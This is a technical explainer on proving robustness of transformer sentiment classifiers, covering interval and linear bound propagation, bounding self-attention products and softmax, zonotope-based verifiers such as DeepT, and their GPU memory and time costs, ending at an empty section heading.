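# Verifying Transformer Models on GPUs: How Bounds Are Computed, How the Computation Is Sped Up, and How Far It Scales

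## What does it mean to verify a transformer, and what has to be computed?

Neural network verification means proving mathematically that a trained network's output has a given property for every input in a given set. A verifier is a program that attempts such a proof. Testing is weaker because it covers only the inputs that somebody runs. The field grew out of program verification, and most of its early work was on image classifiers and small controllers for aircraft. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) later published the first method for transformers, the architecture behind current language models, in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*. They tried it on sentiment classifiers with at most three layers.

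Most verifiers for transformers use bound propagation. It computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, working from the input to the output, whereas inference (running the network normally) computes a single number for each neuron. The bounds hold for all inputs in the set, so one computation can cover infinitely many inputs. Bound propagation needs far more arithmetic and memory than inference, which is why GPUs are useful for it.

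### The property to prove

Nobody can define mathematically what makes a translation, or a reading of a film review, correct. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, concludes that a full proof of correctness is unrealistic for networks that do such tasks. Narrower requirements can be stated mathematically as a precondition on the input and a postcondition on the output. The most studied is robustness, which requires that small changes to an input do not change the answer.

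The running example is a sentiment classifier, a network that labels a review positive or negative. It should give the same label to "This movie is delightful" and "This movie is enjoyable", but trained classifiers do not reliably do so. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) describes word substitutions that preserve a sentence's meaning but change the predicted sentiment from positive to negative. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) still describes language models as vulnerable to such substitutions.

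If only one word can change and it has a short list of synonyms, one can run the network on every variant without a verifier. This is impractical when several words can change, because a twenty-word sentence with five choices for each word has 5²⁰ variants, about 95 trillion. Verifiers therefore enclose the variants in a continuous set and prove the property for the whole set. They can do this because a language model first replaces each word with an embedding, a vector of numbers, and words with similar meanings tend to have embeddings close together. Albarghouthi encloses a word's synonyms in a box that runs from the smallest to the largest value in each coordinate of their embeddings. Shi and colleagues use a ball around the original word's embedding.

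In symbols, let the sentence be X₀, with embeddings x₀⁽¹⁾, …, x₀⁽ⁿ⁾, and let P be the positions at which words may change. The perturbation set S(ε) contains every sequence X for which

‖x⁽ⁱ⁾ − x₀⁽ⁱ⁾‖ₚ ≤ ε for each i in P, and x⁽ⁱ⁾ = x₀⁽ⁱ⁾ for all other i.

The radius ε sets how far an embedding may move, and the norm p sets how to measure the distance. With p = ∞ every coordinate may move by up to ε on its own; with p = 2 the limit applies to the ordinary Euclidean distance; with p = 1 it applies to the sum of the changes in all coordinates. The network f outputs one score for each class, and c is the correct class. The classifier is robust on S(ε) if

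f_c(X) − f_j(X) > 0 for every X in S(ε) and every class j other than c.

Equivalently, the worst-case margin δ(ε), which is the smallest value of this difference over all X and j, must be positive. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) states the problem in almost the same way, except that c is the class the network predicts for the unperturbed sentence. The two versions are the same for correctly classified sentences, which are the ones Shi and colleagues tested.

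The certified radius is the largest ε for which a verifier completes the proof. It applies to embeddings and corresponds only loosely to word substitutions. Almost none of the points in the ball are embeddings of actual words, so the proof requires the network to be robust to many changes that no real substitution would produce. The proof also gives no guarantee for a synonym whose embedding lies outside the ball.

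### Proofs, counterexamples and everything in between

Computing δ(ε) exactly is NP-complete even for simple networks, so bound propagation computes a lower bound on it instead. If the lower bound is positive, δ(ε) is also positive, which completes the proof. If the lower bound is zero or negative, the result is inconclusive because the true margin δ(ε) may or may not be positive.

Suppose, in an example adapted from Albarghouthi, that the verifier has shown that class 1 scores between 0.1 and 0.2 and class 2 between 0.15 and 0.4 on the whole perturbation set. Class 2 may score higher on every input, but the bounds don't rule out an input on which class 1 scores 0.18 and class 2 scores 0.16. Liu and colleagues call it a false alarm when the bounds violate the property but the network does not. A counterexample is a specific input in the set on which the network gives the wrong answer, and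 anyone can confirm it by running the network once.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a property as proved when the property is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds a proof or a counterexample. Bound propagation alone is sound but incomplete, so it can return "unknown". Reluplex, an early complete verifier from 2017, is a constraint solver. It encodes the network as linear constraints and conditions for the activation functions, then searches for an assignment that satisfies all of them and violates the property. If none exists, the property holds. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) notes that Reluplex can take several hours on a network with 300 neurons. Other complete verifiers use branch and bound, which splits an undecided problem into smaller ones and computes bounds for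 each.

Shi and colleagues tested a one-layer transformer trained on SST, a collection of short film-review sentences, by replacing one word at a time. The nearest vocabulary word that flipped the prediction was at an average Euclidean distance of 0.658 from the original word, while their verifier certified an average radius of 0.454. The undecided zone between the proof and the counterexample, where the true radius lies, is fairly narrow for this small model.

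### Inside a transformer layer

Most transformers in this literature are encoders, which read a whole sentence and classify it. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives the full definitions. The input for each word is its embedding plus a vector that encodes its position in the sentence. A stack of identical layers then transforms the resulting sequence of vectors.

A layer begins with self-attention, which mixes information between positions. Three learned matrices project the vector at each position to a query q, a key k and a value v. For a given position, the layer multiplies its query with the key of every position i and divides by the square root of the key length d:

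aᵢ = q·k⁽ⁱ⁾ / √d.

The softmax function takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives positive weights that add up to one. The output at the given position is the sum of the values v⁽ⁱ⁾, each multiplied by its weight. A layer runs several such attention heads in parallel and uses one more matrix to combine their outputs.

Next the layer adds the original vectors back to the result (a residual connection) and normalises. Normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, usually followed by a learned scale and shift. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies an activation function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The usual activation function in verification work is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged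 and sets negative ones to zero. A second residual connection and a second normalisation complete the layer. After the last layer, a pooling step reduces the sequence to one vector, from which the model computes the class scores.

Shi and colleagues trained their models without the division by the standard deviation, which gave tighter bounds at comparable accuracy. Their proofs therefore apply to a slightly different architecture from the one most people train.

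If only "delightful" may change in the running example, its query, key and value vary. Because every position attends to every other, the outputs at "This", "movie" and "is" also vary after one attention step.

For a verifier, the operations in a layer differ mainly in how bounds pass through them. The projections, residual additions and mean subtraction are linear. ReLU and the exponential inside the softmax are nonlinear but act on one number at a time. Attention also multiplies uncertain numbers together, queries with keys and weights with values, and these products need their own bounding method. Most of the ideas for computing bounds already appear in linear operations and ReLU.

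### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value of each neuron. In a linear layer y = Wx + b, where each input xⱼ lies between lⱼ and uⱼ, each output is a sum of terms wⱼxⱼ plus a constant. A term is smallest at xⱼ = lⱼ if wⱼ is positive or at xⱼ = uⱼ if wⱼ is negative, and largest at the other endpoint. For the output y = 3x₁ − 2x₂, with x₁ in [5, 10] and x₂ in [20, 30], the lower bound is 3·5 − 2·30 = −45 and the upper bound is 3·10 − 2·20 = −10.

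For a whole layer, let W⁺ be the weight matrix with its negative entries set to zero, and W⁻ the matrix with its positive entries set to zero. The bounds of the outputs are

lower: W⁺l + W⁻u + b

upper: W⁺u + W⁻l + b.

An equivalent form uses the inputs' midpoints m = (l + u)/2 and half-widths r = (u − l)/2. The outputs then have midpoints Wm + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Taking absolute values prevents positive and negative weights from cancelling in the half-widths, as they can in the midpoints.

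ReLU is even easier to bound. It never decreases as its input grows, so it maps the interval [l, u] to [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)]. The whole procedure takes only a few times as much computation as inference.

For one linear neuron with independent inputs the interval is exact. The loss comes from chaining layers, because the neurons of a layer share inputs and an interval contains no record of that. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give a compact example. Let x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1], and let

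y₁ = x₁ + x₂, y₂ = x₁ − x₂, z = y₁ + y₂.

Substituting the definitions of y₁ and y₂ gives z = 2x₁, so the true range of z is [−2, 2]. Interval arithmetic correctly puts y₁ and y₂ each in [−2, 2], but adding the two intervals puts z in [−4, 4], which is twice as wide. Reaching z = 4 would require y₁ = y₂ = 2, which is impossible because y₁ = 2 only when x₁ = x₂ = 1, and then y₂ = 0. In the plane of y₁ and y₂, the reachable points form a diamond, but the intervals allow the whole square around it, which has twice the area.

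Two layers loosen the bounds by a factor of two here, and the error compounds with depth. Residual connections look especially unfavourable for intervals because they add a vector to something computed from that same vector. On a one-layer SST transformer, Shi and colleagues certified an average radius of 0.454 with their own method, while intervals certified 0.00027. With three layers, their method certified 0.173, and the interval radius fell below one billionth. A region that small contains no replacement word, so certifying it guarantees nothing about substitutions.

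### Linear bounds

The remedy is to bound each neuron by functions of the input in place of fixed numbers. Linear bound propagation finds, for each neuron or output g, coefficients A and constants d such that

A_L·x + d_L ≤ g(x) ≤ A_U·x + d_U

for every x in the perturbation set. In the example above, y₁ has the coefficients (1, 1) and y₂ the coefficients (1, −1). Their sum has the coefficients (2, 0). The two contributions of x₂ cancel, and the range of 2x₁ is [−2, 2], the exact answer.

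Networks made of linear layers alone would never need anything more. ReLU breaks the pattern, and the best-known way of handling it is CROWN, the method of Zhang and colleagues. Let y be the input of a ReLU, with known bounds l and u. If l ≥ 0, the output equals y. If u ≤ 0, the output is 0. Both cases are linear and lose nothing. If l < 0 < u, the function has a kink inside the range, and CROWN encloses it between two lines:

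a·y ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ s·(y − l), with s = u/(u − l) and any a between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the points (l, 0) and (u, u) on the graph of ReLU. The graph bends upwards, so it stays on or below this line between the two points. The lower line passes through the origin and can have any slope a from 0 to 1. CROWN picks the slope that minimises the area between the lower line and the function, which is a·l²/2 on the negative side plus (1 − a)·u²/2 on the positive side. This sum is linear in a, so its minimum is at one end of the range. CROWN therefore uses a = 1 if u is at least as large as |l|, and a = 0 otherwise. An older method, Fast-Lin, gave the lower line the same slope as the upper one. On two larger image classifiers, choosing the lower line's slope raised the average certified radius by 19 to 26 percent over Fast-Lin.

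With these lines in place, CROWN works backwards from the output. To find a lower bound on the margin between class c and class j:

1. Start at the class scores with a row of coefficients A that has 1 for class c, −1 for class j and 0 elsewhere, and with d = 0. The margin equals A times the scores, plus d.
2. At a linear layer with weights W and bias b, substitute the definition of the layer. The constant d grows by A·b, and A becomes AW.
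3. At a ReLU layer, replace each neuron by one of its two lines. A neuron with a positive coefficient gets its lower line and one with a negative coefficient its upper line, because a negative factor turns an upper bound into a lower one. Each coefficient changes by the slope of the chosen line, and the intercepts go into d.
4. Repeat until A multiplies the input x itself.

For an upper bound, the two lines swap roles. Starting from the margin also matters, because bounding the scores of c and j separately and then subtracting would discard what the two scores have in common, as happens with y₁ and y₂ when intervals are used.

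Adding a ReLU to each middle neuron in the example shows how much precision the relaxation loses. The output is now z = ReLU(y₁) + ReLU(y₂), with both y₁ and y₂ in [−2, 2], and its true range is [0, 2]. The upper line for each neuron is y/2 + 1, and adding the two gives z ≤ x₁ + 2, hence z ≤ 3. Interval bounds give z ≤ 4. For the lower bound, l and u are equally far from zero, and the rule sets a = 1. This gives z ≥ y₁ + y₂ = 2x₁, hence z ≥ −2. Interval bounds give z ≥ 0, which is exact, and the linear bound would also be 0 with a = 0. Linear bounds are therefore not tighter than interval bounds on every neuron, and the slope that minimizes the relaxation's area for one neuron can give a loose bound on the output. For this reason, later verifiers tune the slopes by gradient descent.

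### From coefficients to numbers

The backward pass ends with a linear function of the input, and a verdict requires a number. This last step is concretisation: taking the smallest value of A·x + d over the perturbation set. Write x as x₀ plus a displacement v with ‖v‖ₚ ≤ ε. The term A·x₀ is fixed, and the question is how negative A·v can become. By Hölder's inequality, A·v is never below −ε‖A‖∗, where ‖A‖∗ is the dual norm of A, the norm with exponent q such that 1/p + 1/q = 1. Some displacement always attains this value. The minimum is therefore exactly

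A·x₀ + d − ε‖A‖∗,

and the maximum of an upper bound has a plus sign before the last term. No optimisation solver is necessary. If each coordinate may move by ε (p = ∞), the dual norm is the sum of the absolute coefficients. For Euclidean balls it is the Euclidean length of A, and for p = 1 it is the largest absolute coefficient. In the example, x₀ = (0, 0), ε = 1, p = ∞ and A = (2, 0), which gives 0 ± 2. When several words may change, each has a ball of its own, and Shi and colleagues subtract one such term for each perturbed position.

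The lines for a ReLU depend on l and u, the bounds on its input, so the verifier has to find those first. It uses the same method, treating each neuron of an early layer as if it were the output. CROWN runs a backward pass for the first layer, uses the results to set the lines there, runs a longer pass for the second layer, and continues to the end. For m layers of n neurons, Zhang and colleagues put the total on the order of m²n³ operations. Inference on a single input takes about mn² multiplications, so verification takes on the order of mn times as many operations, which is several thousand times as many for four layers of 1,024 neurons. On a single CPU core, CROWN took about a minute for a network with more than 10,000 neurons.

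This computation covers only one value of ε. Changing ε changes l and u, which changes every line in the network, so there is no formula for the certified radius. Zhang and colleagues find it by binary search, repeating the full computation for each value they try. They increase ε if the proof succeeds, decrease it if the proof fails, and stop at a chosen precision.

### What a GPU contributes

The passes for all neurons in a layer are independent, so they can run together. Stacking their coefficient rows gives the coefficient matrix, with one row for each neuron to bound and one column for each neuron in the layer the passes have reached. Step 2 above then multiplies two large matrices, which is the operation GPUs do best.

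The matrices become very large. In the models of Shi and colleagues, the feed-forward part has width 512 and the vectors between layers have 256 entries. For a 32-word sentence in which every entry of every word's vector may vary, a matrix linking every feed-forward neuron to every number entering the layer would have 16,384 rows and 8,192 columns. It would contain 134 million numbers, compared with the 16,384 that inference stores at the same point, and occupy about half a gigabyte. The lower and upper bounds each need one such matrix.

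A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, each executing a sequence of instructions on its own piece of data, such as one entry of a matrix. The hardware runs threads in groups of 32 called warps, and all threads in a warp execute the same instruction together. If some threads in a warp take one branch of a program and the rest take the other, the warp runs both branches in turn, and part of its threads sit idle during each. Step 3 chooses between two lines based on the sign of each coefficient, which can cause this idling if the programmer writes the choice as a branch.

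A kernel is a program launched on the GPU, such as a matrix multiplication or an elementwise addition. Its threads use three kinds of memory. Registers are the fastest. Each belongs to a single thread and holds a few values. Shared memory is also on the chip but somewhat slower, and a block of cooperating threads can use it. Global memory is by far the slowest and the only kind with room for whole matrices. The NVIDIA A40 cards that Vorobyov and Ilyushin used have 48 gigabytes of it each. Registers and shared memory lose their contents when a kernel ends, so one kernel normally passes its results to the next through global memory.

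Slow global memory does not slow matrix multiplication much, because each loaded number is used in many multiplications. The ReLU step, however, multiplies each coefficient only once, after checking its sign and picking a slope, and then writes the result back, so it spends nearly all its time moving data. A straightforward implementation moves even more data because it splits the coefficient matrix into positive and negative parts, multiplies each by its own slopes and adds the results, using a separate kernel for every operation. Each kernel reads its inputs from global memory and writes a full-sized matrix back.

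## How are bounds carried through a self-attention layer?

CROWN's backward pass suits networks that alternate linear layers with activation functions of one variable. Shi and colleagues identified two properties of self-attention that do not fit this pattern. The first is cross-nonlinearity. Attention multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values, and both factors in each product vary over the perturbation set. The second is cross-position dependency, in which the output at each position depends on the input at every position. Cross-nonlinearity requires a new relaxation, while cross-position dependency mostly increases running time and memory use, because a verifier must store coefficients for every pair of positions.

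If only the last word of "This movie is delightful" can change, the first attention layer is fairly easy to bound. The query at "movie" is a fixed vector, so its product with the key at "delightful" is linear in the key. Only the product of the query and key at "delightful" has two varying factors. But the layer's output varies at all four positions, so from the second layer on, nearly every product has two varying factors.

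In the main experiments of Shi and colleagues, which use four attention heads and vectors of 256 entries, each score is a sum of 64 products. A 32-word sentence therefore needs about 262,000 products per layer for the scores and as many again for the weighted sums of values. An earlier verifier for recurrent networks used gradient descent to search for the bounds of each product. Shi and colleagues considered that too slow for transformers, so they derived a formula instead.

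### Two planes around a product

Let x lie in [l_x, u_x] and y in [l_y, u_y]. Neither x − l_x nor y − l_y is ever negative, so (x − l_x)(y − l_y) ≥ 0. Multiplying this out gives a lower bound that is linear in x and y:

xy ≥ l_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·l_y.

The upper bound follows in the same way from (x − l_x)(u_y − y) ≥ 0:

xy ≤ u_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·u_y.

The right-hand sides describe two planes over the rectangle of possible (x, y), one below the curved surface z = xy and one above it. If x is fixed (l_x = u_x), both planes equal the exact product xy.

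Take a query entry q in [−1, 1] and a key entry k in [0, 2]. Substituting the endpoints gives −k for the lower plane and 2q − k + 2 for the upper one. At the four corners the values are:

| q | k | Lower plane, −k | Product, qk | Upper plane, 2q − k + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | −2 | 2 | 2 |

A plane only needs to be checked against the product at the rectangle's corners. With one variable fixed, the product is linear in the other, and so is its difference from the plane. Along any horizontal or vertical line through the rectangle, the difference is therefore smallest at an end of the line, which lies on an edge, and along an edge it is smallest at a corner. Each plane touches the surface at three corners and is off by 4 at the fourth. In general, the largest error is the product of the two widths, u_x − l_x and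 u_y − l_y, and the average error is a quarter of that. Halving both widths cuts the error to a quarter, which is why attention is much easier to bound for small perturbations than for large ones.

Shi and colleagues chose the valid planes that leave the least volume between plane and surface. Such a plane must touch the surface on the border of the rectangle. If it touches at x = l_x, the corner conditions force the coefficient of y to equal l_x and, for the lower plane, cap the coefficient of x at l_y. Raising that coefficient to its cap gives the formula above. If the plane touches at x = u_x instead, the result is a different plane with the same volume. For q and k, this second pair is 2q + k − 2 below and k above. Since the volumes are equal, Shi and colleagues use the first pair everywhere.

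One pair of planes can give a tighter bound than the other even though both enclose the same volume, because q and k usually depend on the same embedding. Suppose q = x and k = 1 − x, where x is a single coordinate in [−1, 1]. The product is x − x², which never exceeds 0.25. The upper plane from the first pair becomes 3x + 1, which can reach 4, while the one from the second pair becomes 1 − x, which can reach only 2. Both bounds are sound but loose. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, exploit the difference by tuning a mixture of the two pairs for each property.

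### From scores to attention weights

Before attention starts, the verifier has linear bounds on every query, key and value entry, written as functions of the embeddings of the perturbed words. It then works through the layer's operations in the same order as inference.

To bound an attention score, the verifier encloses each product q·k between two planes, then replaces q and k in those planes with their own linear bounds. The sign of each coefficient determines whether it uses the lower or the upper bound, as at a ReLU in CROWN. Adding the resulting bounds and dividing by √d gives linear bounds on the score in terms of the embeddings. The verifier then concretises these into a range [l, u], which it needs to bound the exponential.

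The exponential curves upwards, so the straight line through its two endpoints lies above it and any tangent lies below it. The lower bound must stay positive, because the exponentials end up in the denominator of the softmax, and a lower bound of zero or less there would leave the quotient without any finite bound. At the left end of the range, l, the tangent at a point d has the value e^d·(l − d + 1), which is positive only if d < l + 1. Shi and colleagues therefore use the tangent at the midpoint, the natural choice, unless the midpoint is greater than l + 0.99, in which case they use the tangent at l + 0.99. For a range wider than about 2, this keeps the bound positive but leaves it far below the curve at the right end.

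The verifier bounds the sum in the denominator by adding the bounds of its terms. Division is harder because the quotient x/y is curved in y even when x is fixed. The point where it comes closest to a plane can therefore lie between two corners, so the corner check fails. Shi and colleagues instead bound the reciprocal 1/y first, then multiply it by x using the planes already derived for products. The reciprocal of a positive number curves upwards like the exponential, so its upper bound is the line through its endpoints and its lower bound is the tangent at the midpoint. The verifier then uses the product planes again to multiply the attention weights by the values.

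A sentence with two positions is small enough to follow by hand. Let one score be fixed at 0 and the other be s, somewhere in [−0.1, 0.1]. The attention weight to bound is e^s/(e^s + 1). With rounded coefficients, the steps give:

1. exponential: s + 1 ≤ e^s ≤ 1.002s + 1.005
2. sum: s + 2 ≤ e^s + 1 ≤ 1.002s + 2.005
3. reciprocal: 0.499 − 0.250s ≤ 1/(e^s + 1) ≤ 0.501 − 0.250s
4. weight: 0.496 + 0.249s ≤ e^s/(e^s + 1) ≤ 0.506 + 0.302s

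The weight therefore lies between 0.471 and 0.537, which is fairly close to the true range of 0.475 to 0.525. Widening the range of s to [−1, 1] and repeating the same steps gives bounds of 0.006 and 2.69, although the true range is only 0.269 to 0.731 and no softmax weight can exceed 1. The method bounds the numerator and the denominator separately, so when they vary a lot, the bounds mostly fail to reflect that the numerator is also part of the denominator.

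For small perturbations, the linear bounds retain some of this connection between the weights. The other position's weight is 1/(e^s + 1), which step 3 has already bounded. Adding the linear bounds of the two weights puts their sum, which should be 1, between 0.995 and 1.013. Plain intervals would put it between 0.95 and 1.05, even if each weight's interval were exact. The difference matters in the weighted sum of values, where a rise in one weight should offset a fall in the other.

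### Forward through attention, backward everywhere else

The steps above run forward, so each quantity's bounds are functions of the embeddings as soon as they are computed. Shi and colleagues combine these steps with CROWN's backward pass in the same network, using the forward steps for attention layers and the backward pass for everything else (projections, ReLUs and the feed-forward parts).

A purely backward verifier needs on the order of m²n² coefficient matrices for a network with m sub-layers and a sentence with n positions. Each sub-layer is a single step, such as a linear transformation or an activation function. The verifier starts a pass at every sub-layer and takes it through all earlier ones, which makes on the order of m² pairs of sub-layers. Because attention links all positions, each pair of sub-layers needs a separate matrix for every pair of positions.

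In the mixed scheme, a backward pass stops at the nearest earlier attention layer. There it substitutes the bounds that the forward process has stored for that layer's output, which are expressed directly in terms of the embeddings. Between attention layers, each position depends only on itself, so with n positions a pair of sub-layers needs n matrices instead of the n² that the purely backward verifier needs. The forward process adds one matrix per position in each of the m sub-layers, or mn matrices. The total falls to the order of m²n, which should mean roughly 32 times fewer matrices for a 32-word sentence.

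This argument assumes that few words change. A forward matrix has one column for each entry of each perturbed word. If one word of 256 entries is perturbed, the bounds on an attention layer's 8,192 outputs need 8,192 × 256 coefficients, about 2 million. If all 32 words may change, they need 67 million, and the forward matrices are no longer comparable in size to the backward ones. Shi and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that attacks meant to go unnoticed may change only a few words.

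A forward pass through the whole network would take even less computation, but its bounds would be looser. For example, let h = ReLU(x) with x in [−1, 1], and suppose a later layer computes h − h, which is always zero. A backward pass starts from the difference, where h has the coefficient 1 − 1 = 0, and returns exactly zero. A forward pass has already replaced h with two lines, x below and (x + 1)/2 above. It subtracts the lower line from the upper one to get the upper bound, (1 − x)/2, and ends up with a range of −1 to 1 for the difference. Real networks don't compute h − h, but most neurons in a trained network reach later neurons along several paths whose weights partly cancel. Shi and colleagues make the same point with matrices. At each linear layer, the forward process multiplies the gap between its upper and lower coefficients by the absolute values of the weights, whereas the backward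 process multiplies it by the weights themselves, which can cancel.

They tested all three schemes on an NVIDIA TITAN X GPU. The fully backward version was so expensive that they reduced the hidden sizes of their models by 75 percent and let only one word change. The results for Euclidean balls, on SST and on a dataset of Yelp reviews, were:

| Scheme | Yelp: average certified radius | Yelp: time | SST: average certified radius | SST: time |
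|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward throughout | 0.599 | 12.4 s | 0.366 | 12.6 s |
| Backward throughout | 0.947 | 140.4 s | 0.439 | 178.8 s |
| Mixed | 0.946 | 26.0 s | 0.439 | 24.3 s |

The other two norms show the same pattern. Across all the tests, the mixed scheme took 24 to 26.5 seconds, the fully backward one 140 to 181, and the fully forward one 12 to 15. The mixed scheme was almost as precise as the fully backward one, with average radii never more than about 0.2 percent smaller. The fully forward radii were about 60 percent of the fully backward ones on Yelp and a little over 80 percent on SST.

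The measured speedup over the fully backward scheme was between five and eight times, well short of a factor of n for sentences of up to 32 words. Counting matrices leaves out the time taken by the forward process and by the steps the two schemes share, and a GPU can process many small matrices at once. The sample was also small, if it matched the ten sentences per model in the main experiments. The conclusion that mixing is much faster and nearly as tight still seems safe, because the differences are large and hold for both datasets and all three norms.

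### Zonotopes

The other main design represents the possible values of a layer as a zonotope instead of using separate lower and upper bounds. DeepT, the verifier presented in *Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021), takes this approach. According to Albarghouthi, zonotopes were first used in this kind of analysis in 2005, for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete switching, and were first applied to neural networks in 2018.

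A zonotope starts at a centre point and allows movement along a number of fixed directions, each by any amount between −1 and 1 times its length. In coordinates, every neuron has the form

y = c + g₁ε₁ + g₂ε₂ + … + g_Eε_E, with each noise symbol εᵢ in [−1, 1].

All neurons share the same noise symbols and differ only in the centre c and the coefficients gᵢ. The smallest value of y is c − Σ|gᵢ| and the largest is c + Σ|gᵢ|, so computing these bounds (concretisation) takes one pass over the coefficients.

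In the example from the previous section, with x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1], the inputs are ε₁ and ε₂. Then y₁ = ε₁ + ε₂ and y₂ = ε₁ − ε₂, and the zonotope of these two neurons is exactly the diamond of reachable points. The sum y₁ + y₂ is 2ε₁, which has the correct range of [−2, 2]. Linear layers and residual connections lose no precision in this representation because adding and scaling such expressions is exact.

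An ordinary zonotope lets each noise symbol vary independently, so it can describe a box of inputs but not a ball. Enclosing a ball in a box gives a loose approximation in high dimensions. For an embedding with 256 entries, the corners of the smallest box around a Euclidean ball are 16 times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. DeepT's multi-norm zonotope adds a group of noise symbols that obey a joint limit, such as a Euclidean length of at most 1. The half-width of a neuron's range is then the dual norm of its coefficients on that group plus the sum of the absolute coefficients on the remaining symbols. CROWN uses the same formula for concretisation, but without the second term, which covers accumulated errors.

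Nonlinear operations introduce those errors. *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation* (Winninger, Urban and Wei, 2025) gives the general method for functions that curve upwards, such as the exponential and the reciprocal. The verifier encloses the function between two parallel lines and writes the result as the line midway between them plus a new noise symbol, scaled by the distance to either side. For s in [−0.1, 0.1], this gives e^s = 1.002s + 1.0025 + 0.0025ε_new. As in the method of Shi and colleagues, the slope can be no steeper than that of the tangent at l + 1, which keeps the result from going negative.

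The new symbol, ε_new, behaves like any other from then on. In the softmax, e^s appears in both the numerator and the sum below it. Both contain the same ε_new, so part of the error can cancel in the division. Separate lower and upper bounds don't track this shared error, so it can't cancel. However, the parallel lines are more restrictive than CROWN's bounds, which can have different slopes for the same neuron.

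For a product, the verifier multiplies two expressions. The terms with at most one noise symbol stay as they are. The remaining terms each contain two symbols, which a zonotope cannot represent, so the verifier encloses their total in an interval and adds a new symbol for it. Returning to q in [−1, 1] and k in [0, 2], write q = ε₁ and k = 1 + ε₂. Then

qk = ε₁ + ε₁ε₂.

The last term lies in [−1, 1], so qk = ε₁ + ε₃ for a new symbol ε₃, and the product lies between q − 1 and q + 1. These planes are halfway between the two pairs that Shi and colleagues found, and they have the same average error. Their extreme values are −2 and 2, the true range of the product, whereas the upper plane 2q − k + 2 reaches 4.

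The bounds can be tighter if the calculation uses the fact that q and k share a symbol. With q = ε₁ and k = 1 − ε₁, the product is ε₁ − ε₁². A square is never negative, so ε₁² lies in [0, 1], and the product lies between −2 and 1. The true maximum is 0.25, and the two pairs of planes gave upper bounds of 4 and 2. This method takes more computation, because with E noise symbols a product has on the order of E² terms to inspect, while a cruder bound on their total needs only the sums of the absolute coefficients. DeepT has its own rules for dot products and softmax, which its code repository, *DeepT*, describes as a balance between precision and performance.

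Winninger and colleagues, however, argue that classical zonotopes are not expressive enough to handle softmax precisely. A more recent paper, *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026), goes further and states that the literature contained no sound treatment of softmax for sets of inputs. This appears to conflict with DeepT, which had one five years earlier. The paper does explain why shared noise symbols are useful. When one softmax output rises, the others must fall. Subtracting two outputs that share noise symbols preserves this relation, whereas subtracting their intervals loses it.

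### Keeping the number of noise symbols down

Every nonlinear operation can add a symbol, which gives every neuron one more coefficient to store. In a model with the dimensions that Shi and colleagues used, a 32-word sentence produces 4,096 scores, 4,096 exponentials and 4,096 weights per layer across the four heads. It also produces 128 reciprocals, 8,192 attention outputs and up to 16,384 ReLUs that cross zero. If each of these adds a symbol, one layer contributes about 37,000. The layer's 8,192 final outputs would then need about 300 million coefficients, or 1.2 gigabytes in single precision, and each further layer would add about 37,000 more symbols.

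Zonotope verifiers therefore discard some symbols. Albarghouthi describes occasionally projecting out heuristically chosen symbols to keep verification fast. One simple, sound method is to pick the symbols with the smallest effect and, in each neuron, replace them with one new symbol used only in that neuron. The new symbol's coefficient is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients it replaces. Each neuron's range stays the same, and the new zonotope contains the old one.

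Each new symbol belongs to a single neuron, so the verifier can store the symbols as a list of widths, one per neuron, which takes very little memory. *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021) uses this kind of representation and describes it as a zonotope plus a box.

Merging symbols loses the relation between neurons. In the example, merging ε₂ turns y₁ = ε₁ + ε₂ and y₂ = ε₁ − ε₂ into ε₁ + η₁ and ε₁ + η₂, with η₁ and η₂ independent. Each neuron still has the range [−2, 2], but their sum becomes 2ε₁ + η₁ + η₂, which widens its range from [−2, 2] to [−4, 4]. This is as loose as interval arithmetic. Keeping more symbols makes the bounds more precise but uses more memory, so a verifier can set the number to suit the GPU.

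### How DeepT compares

Bonaert and colleagues report average certified radii 28 times as large as those of the previous state of the art. They were also the first to certify transformers against synonym attacks on long sentences in which every word may be replaced by any of its synonyms. Running the network on every combination of synonyms would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long. Robustness to synonyms is closer to what a user of a sentiment classifier would care about than a radius in embedding space. These attacks also change many words at once, which is the case where the method of Shi and colleagues needs the most computation.

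The factor of 28 may well depend on the baseline. Huang and colleagues (2026) judge DeepT notably more efficient than the backward propagation of Shi and colleagues, but no better in verification results. The code that Bonaert and colleagues released includes a different comparison method, CROWN-BaF (backward and forward), which is the mixed scheme. A fully backward pass through attention avoids the looseness of the forward steps but takes much more computation. If the factor of 28 was measured against the mixed scheme, DeepT improves greatly on the fast version of linear bounds in at least some settings, but not on the slow version. An average ratio can also be large mainly because of models on which the older method certified almost nothing.

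Memory was already a practical limit for both designs. DeepT's installation notes list a GPU with at least 11 GB of memory for the experiments that use only CROWN-BaF and DeepT-Fast, a DeepT variant, and at least 24 GB for reproducing all the experiments.

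## How does Faith reorganise the computation for a GPU?

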